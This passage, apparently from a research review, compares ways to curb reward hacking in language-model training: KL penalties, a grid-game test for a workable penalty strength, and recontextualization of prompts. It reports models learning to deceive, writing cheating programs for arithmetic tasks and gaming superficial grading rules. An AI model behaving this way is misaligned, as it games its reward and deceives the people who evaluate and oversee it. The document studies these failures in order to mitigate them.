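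Their remedy penalizes particular bad habits, so a good answer does not lose reward merely because it is unusual. At intervals during training, a language model reads samples of the policy's answers and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then applies these penalties to every answer. This allowed longer training and gave better results on the outside tests, but the method works only for habits that the language model identifies as bad.

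The evidence that KL penalties hold back useful learning comes mainly from math, programming and similar tasks. A strong penalty might also prevent valuable discoveries in counseling or medicine, but this is much harder to measure because researchers would need a reliable way to recognize such discoveries.

### Searching for a penalty strength that works

A penalty of the right strength might stop exploits and still leave room for improvement. Opryshko and colleagues, whose own method accepts or rejects surprising rewards according to the system's current values, tested whether such a strength exists. In each of four small grid games, they compared three policies:

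- a safe policy, which stopped learning after its initial training on data without the exploit
- an exploiting policy, trained on the proxy reward
- an ideal policy, trained on the true reward

Each policy's score is its proxy reward minus λ times its divergence from the safe policy, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence measures how much two policies differ in how often they reach each situation and take each action there. A value of λ is workable if the ideal policy scores higher than the other two.

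Write J for a policy's proxy reward and D for its divergence from the safe policy. If the exploiting policy is farther from the safe policy than the ideal one is, a workable λ must satisfy

(J_exploit − J_ideal) / (D_exploit − D_ideal) < λ < (J_ideal − J_safe) / D_ideal

The lower limit makes the penalty strong enough to rule out the exploit, and the upper limit keeps it weak enough that improving on the safe policy is still worthwhile.

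Suppose a policy's score is its proxy reward minus λ times its divergence from the safe policy. The safe, ideal and exploiting policies earn proxy rewards of 5, 8 and 20, and the ideal policy's divergence is 1. If the exploiting policy's divergence is 9, the ideal policy scores highest for any λ between 1.5 and 3. If the exploiting policy's divergence is only 3, no λ works, because the ideal policy beats the exploiting policy only when λ is above 6 and beats the safe policy only when λ is below 3. No λ works either if the exploiting policy earns more proxy reward than the ideal policy and is at least as close to the safe policy.

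The researchers repeated the test with ten random seeds per game, meaning ten separately trained sets of policies. They used two measures of divergence, KL and the square root of chi-squared. They also tried two ways of adding randomness to the policies. The "softmax" policies favor actions with higher estimated values, and the "mostly greedy" ones take the best-looking action except for a 5% chance of a random one. The table shows the percentage of seeds with a workable λ:

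| Policy type and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, root chi-squared | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax, KL | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly greedy, root chi-squared | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Mostly greedy, KL | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In total, a workable λ existed in 42 of 160 cases, and 29 of those came from Absent Supervisor. There, the shortest route crosses a forbidden cell, and the proxy penalizes this only when a supervisor is present. The safe policy came from a version in which the supervisor is always present, so it had probably already learned to avoid the cell. If so, the ideal policy would need to differ from it very little. In the other three games, a workable λ existed in only 13 of 120 cases.

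The test favors penalties by allowing a different λ for every seed, whereas a designer would have to choose a value without an ideal policy for comparison. But it also considers only three finished policies, and training under a penalty could reach a fourth that achieves part of the improvement without the exploit. The games are also very small, and a better safe policy would make the remaining improvement easier to allow. The results are good evidence that tuning λ may not be enough, but they do not show how often it would fall short with language models.

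The four-response example also fails this test, because the novel good response and the exploit have the same proxy reward and the same divergence. A moderate penalty can still help the careful response, so a penalty can be useful even if it doesn't produce the ideal policy.

Language-model experiments have found both kinds of failure that this test describes. Zhao and colleagues tested a strong KL penalty that suppressed hacking but also most of the learning. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) first trained models to imitate human-like answers, then used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty toward the resulting policy. Larger penalties often reduced correctness substantially across the paper's tasks, yet on arithmetic puzzles that the models could solve by writing code, the hacking rate stayed above 96% at every penalty strength tested. The paper's own method, which combines checkable rewards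 with human demonstrations, reduced that rate to 1%.

*Right in the Right Way* attributes the failure to the penalty, which compares answers token by token. A program that cheats can reuse most of the tokens of an honest one, so it is close to the reference by this measure. A correct solution that takes a new approach may be farther away. When the cheating program is closer than the new solution, raising the penalty makes the problem worse.

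### Changing the prompt instead of penalizing distance

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming without Modifying the Specification* proposes a restraint that needs no penalty on distance. It changes the prompts used in training:

1. The model answers a prompt that discourages some kind of misbehavior, for example by asking it to be honest.
2. The reward function scores the answer as usual, mistakes included.
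3. The developers replace the prompt with a more permissive one, such as an instruction to lie, and train the model as if it had answered that prompt.

The training mostly rewards honest answers and links them to a prompt that allows lying, so the model learns to behave well even when it has permission not to. If it lies and earns a high reward, the training links the lie to the permissive prompt rather than an ordinary one.

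One experiment compared this method with KL penalties in a task where lying could earn more reward than honesty. A lie detector that caught 70% of lies helped label the training data for a reward model. Undetected lies received 2 points, honest answers 1 and detected lies −1. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate of deception by as much as 48.6 percentage points. The rate fell by 1.7 percentage points when the model answered a prompt asking for honesty and was then trained on a neutral prompt.

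A strong enough KL penalty also stopped the model from learning to deceive, but it limited the increase in training reward more than recontextualization did. On true reward, which scores deceptive answers as zero, recontextualization also beat ordinary training at every KL penalty strength tested. At least in this task, much of the learning that the strong penalty prevented was useful and unrelated to deception.

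The contrast between the two prompts is essential. In a separate test, where a model could raise its score by following superficial grading rules, using the same prompt for answering and training increased the gaming, whether that prompt encouraged cheating, discouraged it or did neither. This may help explain why Zhao and colleagues got a less favorable result with inoculation prompting, a related method that asks for the misbehavior during training. In their programming tasks, it reduced hacking only partly and lost most of the gain in accuracy. With two of their test prompts, the trained model was less accurate than the original.

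Recontextualization does not penalize an answer for being rare, so it could discourage an exploit while leaving a good discovery alone. But this works only if the model recognizes the exploit as behavior that the first prompt discourages. If neither the model nor its developers can tell that an answer is wrong, asking for honesty will not prevent it. Developers do not always need to describe the exploit exactly. In the test with superficial grading rules, a general instruction to overfit to the grading criteria worked better as the permissive prompt than one naming the particular exploit.

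Recontextualization also does worse than ordinary training when the reward is already good. With a lie detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4% and raised the true reward from 0.92 to 1.90. With recontextualization, deception fell only to 6.0% and the true reward rose to 1.71. The models also became somewhat worse at following instructions in general, a plausible side effect of training on answers that do not do what the prompt asked.
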